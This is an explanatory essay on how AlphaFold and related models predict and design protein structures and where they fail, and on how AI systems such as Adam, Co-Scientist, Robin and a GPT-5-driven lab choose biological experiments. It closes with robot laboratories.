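| C | MELSGVKA | −1 × 1 = −1 | −1 × 1 = −1 |
| D | MELTGVKA | −1 × 1 = −1 | −1 × −1 = 1 |
| Total | | −4 | 0 |

Positions 2 and 7 always have opposite charges, so their total is as far from zero as it can be, and they probably touch. Position 4 also varies, but independently of position 2, so the total for those two is zero. Positions that never change, such as position 5, provide no evidence about contacts.

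But four species are too few. If each position had an even chance of either letter, two unrelated positions would match perfectly one time in eight. A protein of 150 amino acids has 11,175 pairs of positions, so about 1,400 of them would look like contacts by accident. With 30 independent sequences, the chance for each pair falls to about one in 540 million. Real sequences are less informative, because related species inherit many of the same letters from a common ancestor. Two positions can also change together without touching if both touch a third.

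### From an alignment to coordinates

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for relatives of the protein. One of these databases covers about 2.2 billion sequences. The program puts the relatives in an alignment, with one sequence in each row and matching positions in the same column. If somebody has determined the shape of a relative, the program can use that shape too.

A neural network then works with two tables, one with an entry for each position in each sequence and another with an entry for each pair of positions. The entry for a pair comes to represent how the two positions lie relative to each other in space. The network updates the table of pairs by multiplying and adding across the sequences, much as in the invented example, but it uses many numbers for each amino acid instead of one, and it learns those numbers in training. The table of pairs also influences how the network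 interprets the alignment, and the network uses each table to update the other in 48 successive rounds.

The entries for different pairs also have to be consistent with each other. If position 10 is 5 ångströms from position 50 (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and position 50 is 6 ångströms from position 90, then positions 10 and 90 can't be more than 11 ångströms apart. The three positions form a triangle, so when the network updates the entry for one pair, it uses the entries for the other two sides of each triangle that includes that pair.

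The last part of the network produces the coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece and starts with all the pieces at the same point, facing the same way. It then moves and turns them in several steps. The pieces don't have to stay joined during these steps, so the network can correct one part of the protein without moving the rest. The whole network then runs three more times on its own output. The network also estimates how accurate its prediction is at each amino acid.

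Jumper and colleagues trained the network by comparing its predictions with shapes that experimenters had determined. They also hid letters in the alignments and trained the network to fill them in. In the invented protein, a network that had learned the pattern could fill in a missing K at position 7 of species C from the E at position 2. The researchers therefore didn't have to write a formula for how positions change together. They also didn't have to know the steps by which a real protein folds, and the network doesn't reproduce those steps.

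### Accuracy since 2020

Researchers have tested such programs every two years since 1994 in a blind trial called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* reports that programs improved slowly until 2016 and still could not predict the shapes of difficult proteins. In the 2020 round, CASP14, AlphaFold 2's typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. These figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

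By the 2024 round, CASP16, predictions of single proteins had little room left to improve. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) concludes that most predictions probably agree with experiment as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. Some were good enough to help experimenters correct small errors in their own structures. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports that no target's overall fold came out wrong. Predictions of how several proteins fit together improved enormously between 2020 and 2022, but much less after that.

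According to CASP (2026), the organisers saw signs of a plateau and designed the 2026 round, CASP17, around the remaining weaknesses. The results came out at the end of November. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first for single proteins and for complexes of antibodies with their targets. Its system gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best result. These rankings don't show how close the best predictions came to the real structures.

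Companies and institutes have also built systems that improve on AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, which extended predictions to other molecules such as drugs and DNA. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug company spun off from Google DeepMind, announced a system that more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of predicting how small molecules bind to unfamiliar proteins. In May, Biohub released ESMFold2. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that ESMFold2 beats AlphaFold 3 at predicting complexes of proteins, and that Biohub has used it to predict 1.1 billion structures.

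### Evolutionary history as data

Evolutionary history provided much of the data for predicting protein structure. Experimenters had determined only about 100,000 distinct protein structures by 2021, but databases held billions of sequences. Mutations had changed the proteins, selection had removed many of the changes that spoiled their shape, and sequencing machines let biologists read the results cheaply. Critics of computation, by contrast, often treat history as an obstacle. Roli and colleagues, for example, think an organism's actions depend on its history in a way that an algorithm's don't.

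Jumper and colleagues measured how much this record mattered by removing two large databases, which include sequences from soil and seawater. AlphaFold 2's average score on the CASP14 proteins fell by 6.1 points out of 100. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. Accuracy dropped sharply when a protein had fewer than about 30 relatives, while additional relatives beyond about 100 made little difference.

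Evolution probably made the problem easier in another way. Levinthal doubted that a random chain of 150 amino acids would fold into a unique shape. Cells mostly need proteins that fold reliably, so natural proteins are likely to be more predictable than most possible chains.

General-purpose AI systems also depend on this record. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which write and run their own programs, on predicting structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they couldn't. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that such models mostly remember proteins from their training.

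AlphaFold's success undermines the idea that a long and accidental history makes something impossible to compute. The network didn't have to replay evolution, only to find the traces it had left in the sequences of related proteins. Those traces were useful because the proteins' shapes stayed nearly the same while their sequences changed. They reveal much less about how a lineage acquires something new, as when Lenski's *E. coli* began to use citrate, so predicting a protein's shape from its relatives is very different from predicting what evolution will do next.

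### Where the predictions fail

Proteins with few relatives remain harder to predict. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* advises caution with proteins that have no detectable relatives, and mentions viral proteins as a likely problem. Newer models have reduced this weakness. In CASP16, AlphaFold 3 beat a version of AlphaFold 2 by more than ten points out of 100 on seven proteins, three of them viral. ESMFold2 uses a language model that Biohub (2026) trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, so it can apply patterns learned from one protein family to another. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist, told Callaway and Naddaf that the first ESMFold was not especially good at unusual proteins, and that he wanted to know how well ESMFold2 handles them.

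Antibodies are a product of adaptation within one animal's lifetime. The immune system shuffles and mutates antibody genes until some of the antibodies stick to a new microbe. An antibody and its target have usually not evolved together over millions of years, so an alignment contains no record of how they fit. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* identifies this as a cause of AlphaFold 2's lower accuracy on these complexes and notes that AlphaFold 3 has a different design that doesn't rely on such a record. In CASP16, the most successful group combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based method but still did poorly on three of eight targets. ESMFold2 has since improved on AlphaFold 3 for antibodies as well.

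Some proteins have more than one shape. KaiB, part of the daily clock in certain bacteria, refolds from one structure into a different one as the clock runs. In 2022 Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested AlphaFold 2 on 98 proteins that switch folds, and 94% of its predictions matched one known shape but not the other. In 2024 they and their colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of predictions with several versions of AlphaFold. These captured both shapes for about a third of the proteins that had probably been in the training data, but for only one of seven that hadn't been. This suggests that the successes depended partly on memorized structures from the training data.

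Comparing a protein with its evolutionary relatives can sometimes reveal the missing shape. Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues divided KaiB's relatives into groups with similar sequences and gave AlphaFold 2 one group at a time. It predicted one fold for some groups and the other fold for the rest. They also used the method to choose three mutations that switched a KaiB protein from one fold to the other in the laboratory. Porter and others dispute how the method works and how widely it applies. In CASP16, the assessors counted partial successes on five of ten targets with several distinct shapes, but only one prediction of a previously unknown shape was highly accurate.

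Other proteins move continuously instead of switching. In CASP16, entrants had to predict the whole range of positions taken up by a flexible link of six amino acids between two parts of a bacterial protein. None of the 35 entries came close to matching both kinds of measurement used to check them. Microsoft's BioEmu, published in 2025, reduces this problem by learning from long physical simulations as well as from fixed structures. It generates thousands of plausible shapes for a protein and estimates how common each is, using a tiny fraction of the computing that a simulation needs.

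Single mutations are difficult for a different reason. Changing one letter barely alters the alignment, so AlphaFold 2 often predicts almost the same shape. Sometimes that prediction is correct but doesn't reveal the mutation's effect. In sickle-cell disease, one changed amino acid leaves the shape of haemoglobin nearly intact but makes the molecules stick together. In 2023 Google DeepMind adapted AlphaFold into AlphaMissense, which predicts whether a mutation is likely to cause disease without predicting a new shape. It classified 89% of the 71 million possible single changes in human proteins as probably harmful or probably harmless, relying heavily on which changes have persisted through evolution.

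A protein's effect in a cell also depends on how strongly it binds to other molecules. In CASP16, entrants ranked potential drugs by how tightly they bind to a protein. The best ranking put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving entrants the experimental structures didn't improve the rankings, so knowing the shape wasn't enough. Boltz-2, released in 2025 by researchers at MIT and the company Recursion, did better on the same problem. It came close to the accuracy of physical calculations while running about a thousand times faster.

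Even a perfect structure predictor would leave out most of what happens in the cell. AlphaFold 2 receives only a protein's sequence and related sequences, so it makes the same prediction whether the cell is starving or well fed. With AlphaFold 3, a researcher can include a drug, a metal ion or a chemical change to the protein, but has to know beforehand that it will be present. Virtual-cell models address the separate and much harder problem of predicting which proteins a cell will make in new conditions.

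### Proteins that evolution never made

The models can help design proteins with no natural relatives, which suggests they do more than repeat evolution's examples. In 2023 Joseph Watson, David Baker and colleagues described RFdiffusion, which starts from randomly placed amino acids and gradually rearranges them into a plausible protein. A second program then finds a sequence likely to fold that way. The researchers designed proteins to bind five targets of medical interest and tested fewer than 100 designs for each. About 19% of the designs bound, roughly a hundred times the rate of earlier methods. They determined the structure of one design attached to a flu protein, and it was almost identical to the prediction.

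Success rates have risen since then. BindCraft, published in 2025, changes a protein's sequence until AlphaFold 2 predicts that it will bind the target. On average, about 46% of the designs bound, ranging from 10% to 100% depending on the target. One design blocked a birch-pollen allergen from attaching to antibodies in samples from people with the allergy. In the same year, the company Chai Discovery designed antibodies for 52 targets, testing at most 20 designs for each. About 16% of the designs bound, and half of the targets had at least one success.

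The latest design models can also design enzymes. UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) introduces RFD4-Proteina, which Baker's institute built with the chip company NVIDIA. Its success rates on computer benchmarks are five to ten times higher than those of earlier models, and its designs also worked in laboratory tests. One researcher used it to design an enzyme that breaks down a pesticide many times better than his previous best. The new design took a few days, while the earlier one had taken months.

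These results are good evidence that the models have learned something more general than a list of natural proteins. A 2022 experiment by James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov also supports this. They gave AlphaFold 2 candidate shapes for a protein but no related sequences, and it was very good at telling accurate shapes from inaccurate ones. They concluded that the network had learned an approximate version of the physics, and needed related sequences mainly to find a roughly correct starting shape. Jumper and colleagues had suggested similar roles for the sequences and the learned physics.

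But design is easier than prediction in one respect. A designer can choose among an enormous number of sequences and needs only one that works, whereas a natural protein's sequence is fixed. Designers usually discard designs with low confidence scores from the model, and many designs are simpler and more stable than natural proteins. A success rate of 46% therefore doesn't mean that the model would correctly predict the structures of 46% of unfamiliar proteins. Binding in a test tube is also only an early step towards a medicine.

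### A fixed target with a clear score

A critic could accept all this and reply that protein structure is an unusually convenient problem. The input is an exact string of letters, and the answer is a set of coordinates that anyone can compare with an experiment. The training data already existed, because AlphaFold built on decades of experimental work (Rothman, 2023, *Starting at Go*). In Jaeger's terms, this is close to a small world. An adapting organism has no fixed target, because what counts as a good response depends on its needs and surroundings.

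This reply seems largely right, and it helps to explain why machine learning succeeded with protein structure before it succeeded with cells. RNA shows how much the data matter. RNA molecules also fold into shapes, but in CASP16 deep learning predicted those shapes no better than older methods did, and both did very badly when no related structure was available. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is probably a shortage of examples. The public structure database gained only 116 RNA-only entries in 2024. RNA is no more alive than protein, so being alive doesn't explain why it is harder to predict. Poor predictions about cells might likewise be due to a lack of suitable data, so the critic's reply supports the claim of practice much more than the claim of principle.

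The distinction between a fixed target and an adapting organism is also not sharp. When a protein has several shapes, scoring predictions becomes uncertain. The CASP16 assessors noted that a prediction matching no known structure might still be a real shape that nobody had observed yet.

The immune system would provide a test closer to adaptation. During an infection, the cells that make antibodies mutate their antibody genes, and those whose antibodies bind more tightly tend to survive and multiply. The antibodies evolve this way within a few weeks, and researchers can measure how tightly each one binds. To predict the course of this evolution, a model would have to rank thousands of antibodies that differ by only one or two amino acids. This requires predicting both the effects of single mutations and binding strength, and current models are worse at each than at predicting shape. The model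 would also have to allow for chance, since the same infection can lead to different antibodies in two genetically identical mice. A fair test would therefore compare the range of antibodies the model predicts with the range that many such mice produce.

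## AI systems that choose biological experiments

In a closed-loop experiment, software chooses a test, receives the result from real cells or molecules, and uses it to choose the next test. The software needs far less knowledge of the organism than a simulation does, because the laboratory can measure what a simulation would have to predict, such as which antibodies a mouse will make. But tests take time and money, so the software needs a good way of choosing them.

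### How software picks the next test

Suppose a researcher wants yeast to grow as fast as possible, and a program has to decide which of three growth media to try next. From earlier tests on similar media, it has estimated how many times the yeast will double in a day in each one, and how uncertain each estimate is. A common rule gives each medium a score:

score = predicted result + k × uncertainty

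The number k sets how much the program values finding out about media it knows little about. Here are some invented figures:

| Medium | Predicted doublings | Uncertainty | Score if k = 0 | Score if k = 2 | Score if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| B | 7.5 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 9.1 | 10.7 |
| C | 5.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.0 |

With k = 0, the program picks A, the safe choice, and may never test B, which could be better. With k = 4, it picks C, which is probably poor but might be excellent. With k = 2, it picks B. If B then gives only 7.0 doublings, the uncertainty about B shrinks to perhaps 0.2, its score drops to 7.4, and A now has the highest score. If C shares an ingredient with B, the program also lowers its estimate for C without testing it.

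A program that tests competing explanations needs a rule for choosing the experiments that best narrow them down. Suppose four genes are equally likely to be the one that makes a certain enzyme. A test that splits them into two pairs always leaves two candidates. A test that separates one gene from the other three leaves one candidate a quarter of the time and three the rest of the time, or 2.5 on average, so the even split is better unless it costs much more. In 2004 Ross King and colleagues gave a robot a similar rule that also considered the price of each test, and used the robot to rediscover the functions of known yeast genes. The robot did about as well as people. Always choosing the cheapest test cost three times as much as using the robot's rule, and choosing at random cost a hundred times as much.

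### Adam and the missing yeast genes

King's group then built a larger robot, Adam, and used it to search for the genes that encode "orphan" enzymes in baker's yeast (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009, *The Automation of Science*). Biologists think these enzymes exist because yeast carries out the reactions they catalyze, but don't know which genes encode them.

Adam's software contained a model of yeast metabolism with about 1,200 genes and 800 substances. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how the software used it to design experiments. For each orphan enzyme, the software looked up the genes that encode the same enzyme in other species, then searched the yeast genome for similar ones. Each match became a hypothesis that the yeast gene encodes the orphan enzyme. The software then used the model to deduce which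 nutrients should affect the growth of yeast that lacked the gene. The robot grew this yeast and normal yeast, each with and without the nutrient, and compared their growth. The normal yeast served as a control, since a nutrient that helps both equally has an effect that doesn't depend on the missing gene.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 that had no earlier evidence. Six of the others already had strong evidence in the literature, but Adam's incomplete database didn't include it. Adam's growth data failed to support one of those six, so it missed at least one correct answer. The researchers also purified the proteins made by three of the genes and confirmed by hand that they carry out the predicted reaction. One of the three was among the six already in the literature, so only two of the 12 new findings had this more direct support.

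One of Adam's conclusions was probably wrong. The growth data seemed to show that a particular gene encodes the enzyme glutaminase. However, the gene's protein helps regulate metabolism, which could produce the same growth pattern, and Adam's model didn't include this kind of regulation. Sparkes and colleagues add that the protein might do both jobs. More growth tests of the same kind wouldn't necessarily have exposed the mistake, because a program can use experiments to test only the explanations its model includes.

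People chose Adam's goal and framed its question. Researchers at the University of Cambridge helped build the model and designed the basic format of the experiments. Adam did nearly all the manual work, while a technician supplied materials and removed waste. King and colleagues anticipate the objection that Adam's discoveries were already implicit in how they had set up the problem. They reply that the knowledge was modest but not trivial, and that three of the genes may be the answer to a 50-year-old puzzle. I think this is fair, since nobody had drawn those conclusions before Adam did.

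### Hypotheses from the literature

Adam could only link yeast genes to enzymes, but language models can propose hypotheses about anything scientists have written about. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes Google's AI co-scientist, now called Co-Scientist, as a group of programs built on the Gemini model that propose hypotheses, criticise and rewrite them, and rank them in tournaments. Researchers give it a goal, decide which of its proposals to test, and do the experiments.

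Gary Peltz of Stanford University used Google's AI Co-Scientist to look for drugs against liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. He told PsyPost, in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, that his prompt specified both the research area (chemical control of gene activity) and the method (testing on small liver-like tissues grown in his laboratory). According to Google DeepMind (2026), two of the three drugs Co-Scientist selected blocked fibrosis, while neither of the two Peltz picked himself had any benefit. The best drug, an existing cancer treatment called vorinostat, blocked 91% of a damage response that can lead to scarring.

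Five drugs are too few to compare Peltz with the software. If exactly two of the five work, a random split into groups of three and two would put both working drugs in the group of three 30% of the time. The result is better evidence that Co-Scientist can find promising drugs than that it chooses better than an expert. A handful of papers had also already linked one of the two successful drugs to liver fibrosis, so the idea wasn't entirely new.

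*Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, from Imperial College London, describes another test. José Penadés and his colleagues gave the system a question about bacteria that they had studied for over ten years and had recently answered in unpublished experiments. Its leading hypothesis matched their finding. Penadés said that all the information it needed had already been published, but in separate places. The researchers had been slow to find the answer partly because they had wrongly assumed a limit on how the process worked, and the system may have succeeded because it wasn't constrained by that assumption. Even so, people had already identified the question as a good one.

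Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, started with only the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, *Robin*, 2025). After reviewing 151 papers, it proposed ten possible mechanisms and ranked them. It chose the strategy of helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, selected a type of test for this, and proposed 30 existing drugs.

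The researchers tested five of Robin's top candidates. They used fluorescent beads instead of the debris Robin had suggested because they already had the beads. One drug, Y-27632, made the cells take up more beads. Robin then recommended measuring which genes the drug affects and proposed more drugs. The researchers tested ten of these, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

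Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold compared with untreated cells, but a human analysis of the same data found only a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses found an increase, but a difference this large could easily lead a program that uses effect sizes to choose the wrong tests next. Robin can run ten separate analyses and look for a consensus, which reduces the effect of random differences between runs but doesn't correct an error that all ten share.

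The finding was partly new. Ghareeb and colleagues say that nobody had proposed treating dry macular degeneration with this class of drugs for their effect on clearing debris. But one paper in Robin's search had already shown that Y-27632 helps these cells from human donors take up material. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Robin's makers accepted that this was not yet a "move-37" moment, referring to an AlphaGo move that astonished Go experts. The work published in *Nature* in May 2026 included a less obvious proposal. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, by Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, reports that Robin suggested KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the cells' daily rhythm. To their knowledge, nobody had proposed that mechanism before.

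Neither system's drugs have been shown to help patients. Nature Asia reports that the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, and that both teams want a scientist to stay involved throughout. An older approach has got further. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) describes how software combined text mining with other data to identify a protein called TNIK as a drug target. In 2025 Zuojun Xu and colleagues reported a trial of the resulting drug in 71 people with a lung-scarring disease. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so a larger trial could give a different result.

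### Cheaper protein from a cell extract

OpenAI and the company Ginkgo Bioworks gave the language model GPT-5 a much narrower task and far more experiments. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had it look for mixtures that would make a fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible through cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins without living cells, using the contents of broken-open bacteria, DNA and other ingredients.

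GPT-5 designed plates of small reactions that make a protein. A separate program rejected designs that Ginkgo's robots couldn't carry out, and the robots ran the rest. Each plate contained four copies of each of 78 mixtures, plus positive and negative controls and known amounts of the pure protein for comparison. GPT-5 received the results and designed the next round. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier mixture, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

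People contributed more to this than the word "autonomous" suggests. Before the fourth round, they improved the bacterial extract, changed the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and a paper describing the earlier record. Costs then fell sharply, but nobody can tell how much each change helped because they were all made at once. The researchers also compared their results with the earlier record rather than with another way of choosing mixtures, such as the scoring rule for yeast media, so the comparison doesn't show that a language model chooses better than a simpler program would.

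The prices also suggest caution. Bacterial extract and DNA made up over 90% of the cost of the earlier mixture. Ginkgo's standard reaction used less of both, and GPT-5 varied mainly the other ingredients. If the extract and DNA had cost as much per litre as before, the new mixture would have cost about $530 a gram, a saving of 24% instead of 40%. The mixture still produced more protein from less extract and DNA, which is impressive.

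GPT-5 also went beyond the options it was given. It noted that supposedly identical reactions were giving very different results, and the researchers changed some ingredients to fix this. It also proposed more than 20 ingredients that weren't on its list. The researchers added those they could buy, and several ended up in the best mixtures. Before it had the paper on the earlier record, GPT-5 had suggested some of the cheap ingredients that made that record possible. Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm can't get outside the categories it starts with. Here a program identified useful additions to its list of options, although people had to buy them.

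The final recipes were new, but Smith and colleagues compare the improvement to what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called "normal science", in which researchers solve puzzles within a framework they already accept. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result concerns one protein and one type of extract. When Smith and colleagues tried to make 12 other proteins with one of the mixtures, it produced six of them in amounts large enough to see in a standard test.

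### Agents that design molecules

More recent systems choose molecules as well as conditions. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test in which its Claude models designed new small proteins to attach to given targets (Vonk 2026, *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*). Anthropic set the task and chose the targets, while Claude decided which existing protein-design programs to use and ran them. Two outside companies made and tested the designs. Of 1,320 designs, 354 attached to their targets, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements.

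In October, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* described agents that design molecules, test them on laboratory robots and use the results to improve the next designs. The agents found proteins that bind very tightly to cancer targets. 科学网's *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, a Chinese news report, describes what went wrong in a search for molecules that bind myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. The system appeared to have found better molecules, but a control showed that they weren't really recognising myoglobin, so the system changed its design rules instead of continuing to improve the wrong thing. The next round went better. People still review the molecules, check the plans and supervise the robots.

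### Who decides what to ask

AI systems that run experiments in a closed loop get some of their data directly from the world. Adam got its growth curves from yeast, and GPT-5 got its yields from reactions that nobody had tried before. In Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, a philosopher of science argues that AI may never be able to automate science, because models learn from human scientists and not directly from the world. That reason doesn't fully apply to these systems. Critics also often say that machines can solve problems but can't frame them, and people decided what the instruments in these experiments would measure. Adam's mistake about glutaminase shows how much can depend on such decisions.

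Whether machines can frame problems depends on how much framing the critics have in mind. The Ginkgo experiments required almost none, because people had already decided that the program should reduce cost per gram. Adam had to propose explanations, but each one was that a particular gene encodes a particular enzyme.

Robin went further by turning the name of a disease, macular degeneration, into a specific question that a laboratory could answer. A request for a treatment doesn't specify whether the trouble lies in inflammation, blood supply or the clearing of debris, or how to test a drug against it. A graduate student who worked this out would get credit for framing a problem, so machines can do at least some of this work.

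People chose the questions these systems worked on, including the disease, the enzymes, the protein and the binding targets. A laboratory scientist quoted in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* says that AI agents don't know what interests researchers, so people must choose what is worth pursuing. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, also expects scientists to choose which experiments to pursue, while AI reviews the hypotheses as results come in.

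AI systems that choose experiments work toward goals that people give them. This is weak evidence that machines couldn't choose worthwhile questions, because the builders of these systems designed them to accept a goal. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* describes a system called SAGA that goes a little further and can revise its objective when early results suggest that the original one is unproductive. SAGA still works toward a broader aim that people gave it, which fits Jaeger's point that an algorithm's goals come from outside. But scientists also take many of their goals from patients, employers and funders, and we don't usually conclude that they can't frame problems.

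A fairer test would give a program and a group of experienced biologists the same field and budget and let each choose its own questions. Other biologists would judge the results a few years later without knowing who had chosen which question. If the program's questions were consistently less useful, the critics would have evidence of a real weakness, but no evidence that it is permanent.

### When the organism changes between tests

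Adaptation can still cause problems in a closed loop because living things can change in response to a test. The scoring rule for yeast media assumes that a medium would give much the same result on Monday and Friday. In Novick and Weiner's experiments, whether *E. coli* used its lactose genes at a given concentration depended on what the bacteria had experienced earlier. A program without a record of that history could attribute its effects to the latest medium.

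Adam largely avoided this problem by starting its experiments with frozen yeast strains. The Ginkgo reactions avoided it too, because a cell extract can't evolve or learn. These successes show that software can study living material well when researchers can keep resetting it, but they are weaker evidence about following one animal or patient for months.

A program could include the organism's history in its predictions, but it would then have to distinguish many more possibilities, and Zitnik points out that biological tests are already slow, costly and only partly informative. It could also repeat old tests to check whether their results still hold. Each repeat would take the place of a new test, so the faster an organism adapts, the fewer new tests the program could run.

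## Robot laboratories and the time that living material takes

After a program chooses an experiment, someone still has to carry it out, and the cells need time to respond. The strongest version of the claim about research is that AI can do little to shorten either delay. Cells vary from day to day, and experienced people notice things that written protocols leave out. Growth, ageing and clinical trials can take years, however clever the researchers are.

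In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty quotes an example from Sam Rodriques, who runs FutureHouse, the laboratory behind Robin. One of Rodriques's projects in London kept failing, and his group took six months to discover that a chemical was leaching out of a rubber gasket and interfering with an enzyme. Rodriques argues that a robot would have to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that shouldn't be there. But people needed six months to find the problem, so the example is better evidence that experiments have hidden causes of failure than that people are good at spotting them.

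How an experimenter picks up an animal can affect its behaviour. BioMedサーカス.com's *手の値段* (2026), a Japanese essay on laboratory skill, describes a British study of mouse handling. Mice lifted by the tail stayed anxious even after repeated handling, while mice scooped up in the hands or carried in a tunnel soon approached their handlers willingly. A protocol probably just says to take the mouse out of its cage, without specifying how. The essay reports that a search found no evidence that machines can lift, hold and inject animals as well as people can.

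The time spent waiting for cells to grow is easier to quantify. According to McCarty, *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes at best, and human cells about once a day. One cell needs 20 doublings to become a million, which takes *E. coli* less than seven hours and human cells nearly three weeks. Researchers can sometimes switch to a faster-growing organism, although they can't study a human liver disease in bacteria. *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, would reach a million cells in just over three hours.

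### Laboratories in Tokyo and Boston

In April 2026 the Institute of Science Tokyo opened a laboratory where robots do the experiments. The university's Robotics Innovation Center says the laboratory became fully operational on 1 April. The best-known machine there is the Maholo LabDroid, a two-armed humanoid robot that works alongside automated liquid handlers, incubators and measuring instruments.

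The widely repeated numbers come from the press. A report by the Japanese agency Kyodo, carried by Bernama, said that there were ten robots and no human staff, and that the university plans to have about 2,000 robots by 2040. Those robots would do almost everything, from proposing hypotheses to testing them. The center mentions only "multiple robotic systems" and sets no target. According to BioMedサーカス.com, a researcher there told *Nature* that he wanted a factory-sized facility with thousands of robots by 2040 or 2050. The figure of 2,000 therefore seems to be more an ambition than a fixed plan.

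The robots follow a program to measure out reagents, move dishes in and out of incubators, and grow cells. People write and adjust the programs, manage the machines and teach other researchers to use them. "No human staff" seems to mean that nobody is stationed in the room. Researchers at RIKEN, a Japanese national institute, pointed out in March 2026 that automation creates its own chores, which they call "care". Someone has to plan the schedule, lay out and refill the supplies, maintain the instruments and deal with breakdowns. The researchers hope to have a room where most of this is automated by early 2028.

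Riddle (2026) reports in *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* that Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston has replaced laboratory benches with carts that each hold an instrument and a robotic arm. A track carries samples between them. These robots ran GPT-5's experiments on protein synthesis, and the model also did some of the paperwork. Reshma Shetty, one of Ginkgo's founders, told Riddle that "the really wild moment" was first seeing a notebook entry the model had written. People still prepared the reagents and improved the protocol.

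Those six rounds of experiments took six months, although a cell-free reaction takes only hours. Most of that time must have gone to other work, such as preparing materials, running hundreds of plates and deciding what to change.

The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes new materials by mixing and baking powders, offers a rough comparison because it uses no living material. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that it runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams at night, the robots can't always fix it, so a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it from bed. The laboratory's speed didn't make its conclusions reliable. It had to correct a prominent 2023 paper after outsiders questioned whether its materials were new.

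### Passing cells to a new dish

Most laboratories that grow human cells have to passage them every few days, which means moving some of them to a new dish before they run out of room. BioMedサーカス.com breaks this job into steps, which one can sort roughly as follows:

| Step | What machines do well | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Decide that the dish is ready | Photograph it at regular intervals | Telling crowded cells from sick ones |
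| Remove the old liquid and wash the cells | Move exact volumes | Noticing that the liquid is an odd colour |
| Add trypsin, an enzyme that loosens the cells | Add the right amount and keep time | Seeing when the cells have rounded up and begun to detach |
| Stop the enzyme, collect the cells and spread them in a new dish | Divide them evenly | Deciding whether they are healthy enough to use |

The trypsin step is the hardest to write down. A protocol may specify three to five minutes, but the right time depends on the type of cell and its condition that day. Cells stay stuck to the dish if the time is too short and are damaged if it is too long. A machine that always waits four minutes will sometimes stop too early or too late, while an experienced person watches the cells through a microscope and stops when they look ready.

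Machines can also monitor cell cultures. Lab Manager describes a system that photographed its cultures and used machine learning to recognise the state of the cells and predict their growth. It then chose and scheduled the next steps, which a robot carried out. The system ran for ten days without any help, which was useful when COVID-19 closed the laboratory. It grew a standard line of human kidney cells, so this was a fairly easy case. Still, it used the photographs to determine when a dish was ready, a judgement that is supposed to require experience.

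According to the Japanese essay, judgement is hard to hand over because skilled people can't say what they are looking at. Many senior researchers tell students that they will know the right moment when they see it. This makes a protocol hard to write, but it is less of a problem for machine learning, because an expert who can't describe the right moment can still press a button when it arrives, and a program can learn from a few thousand labelled pictures. Rare faults like the leaking gasket are harder to learn, because nobody has thousands of pictures of them.

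Poor written instructions also cause trouble when people do the work. In 2022, researchers used software to extract claims from 12,260 papers about how drugs change gene activity in breast-cancer cells. They tested 74 with a laboratory robot called Eve and found significant support for 22. Some of the other results may have depended on details the papers omitted, though some were probably wrong.

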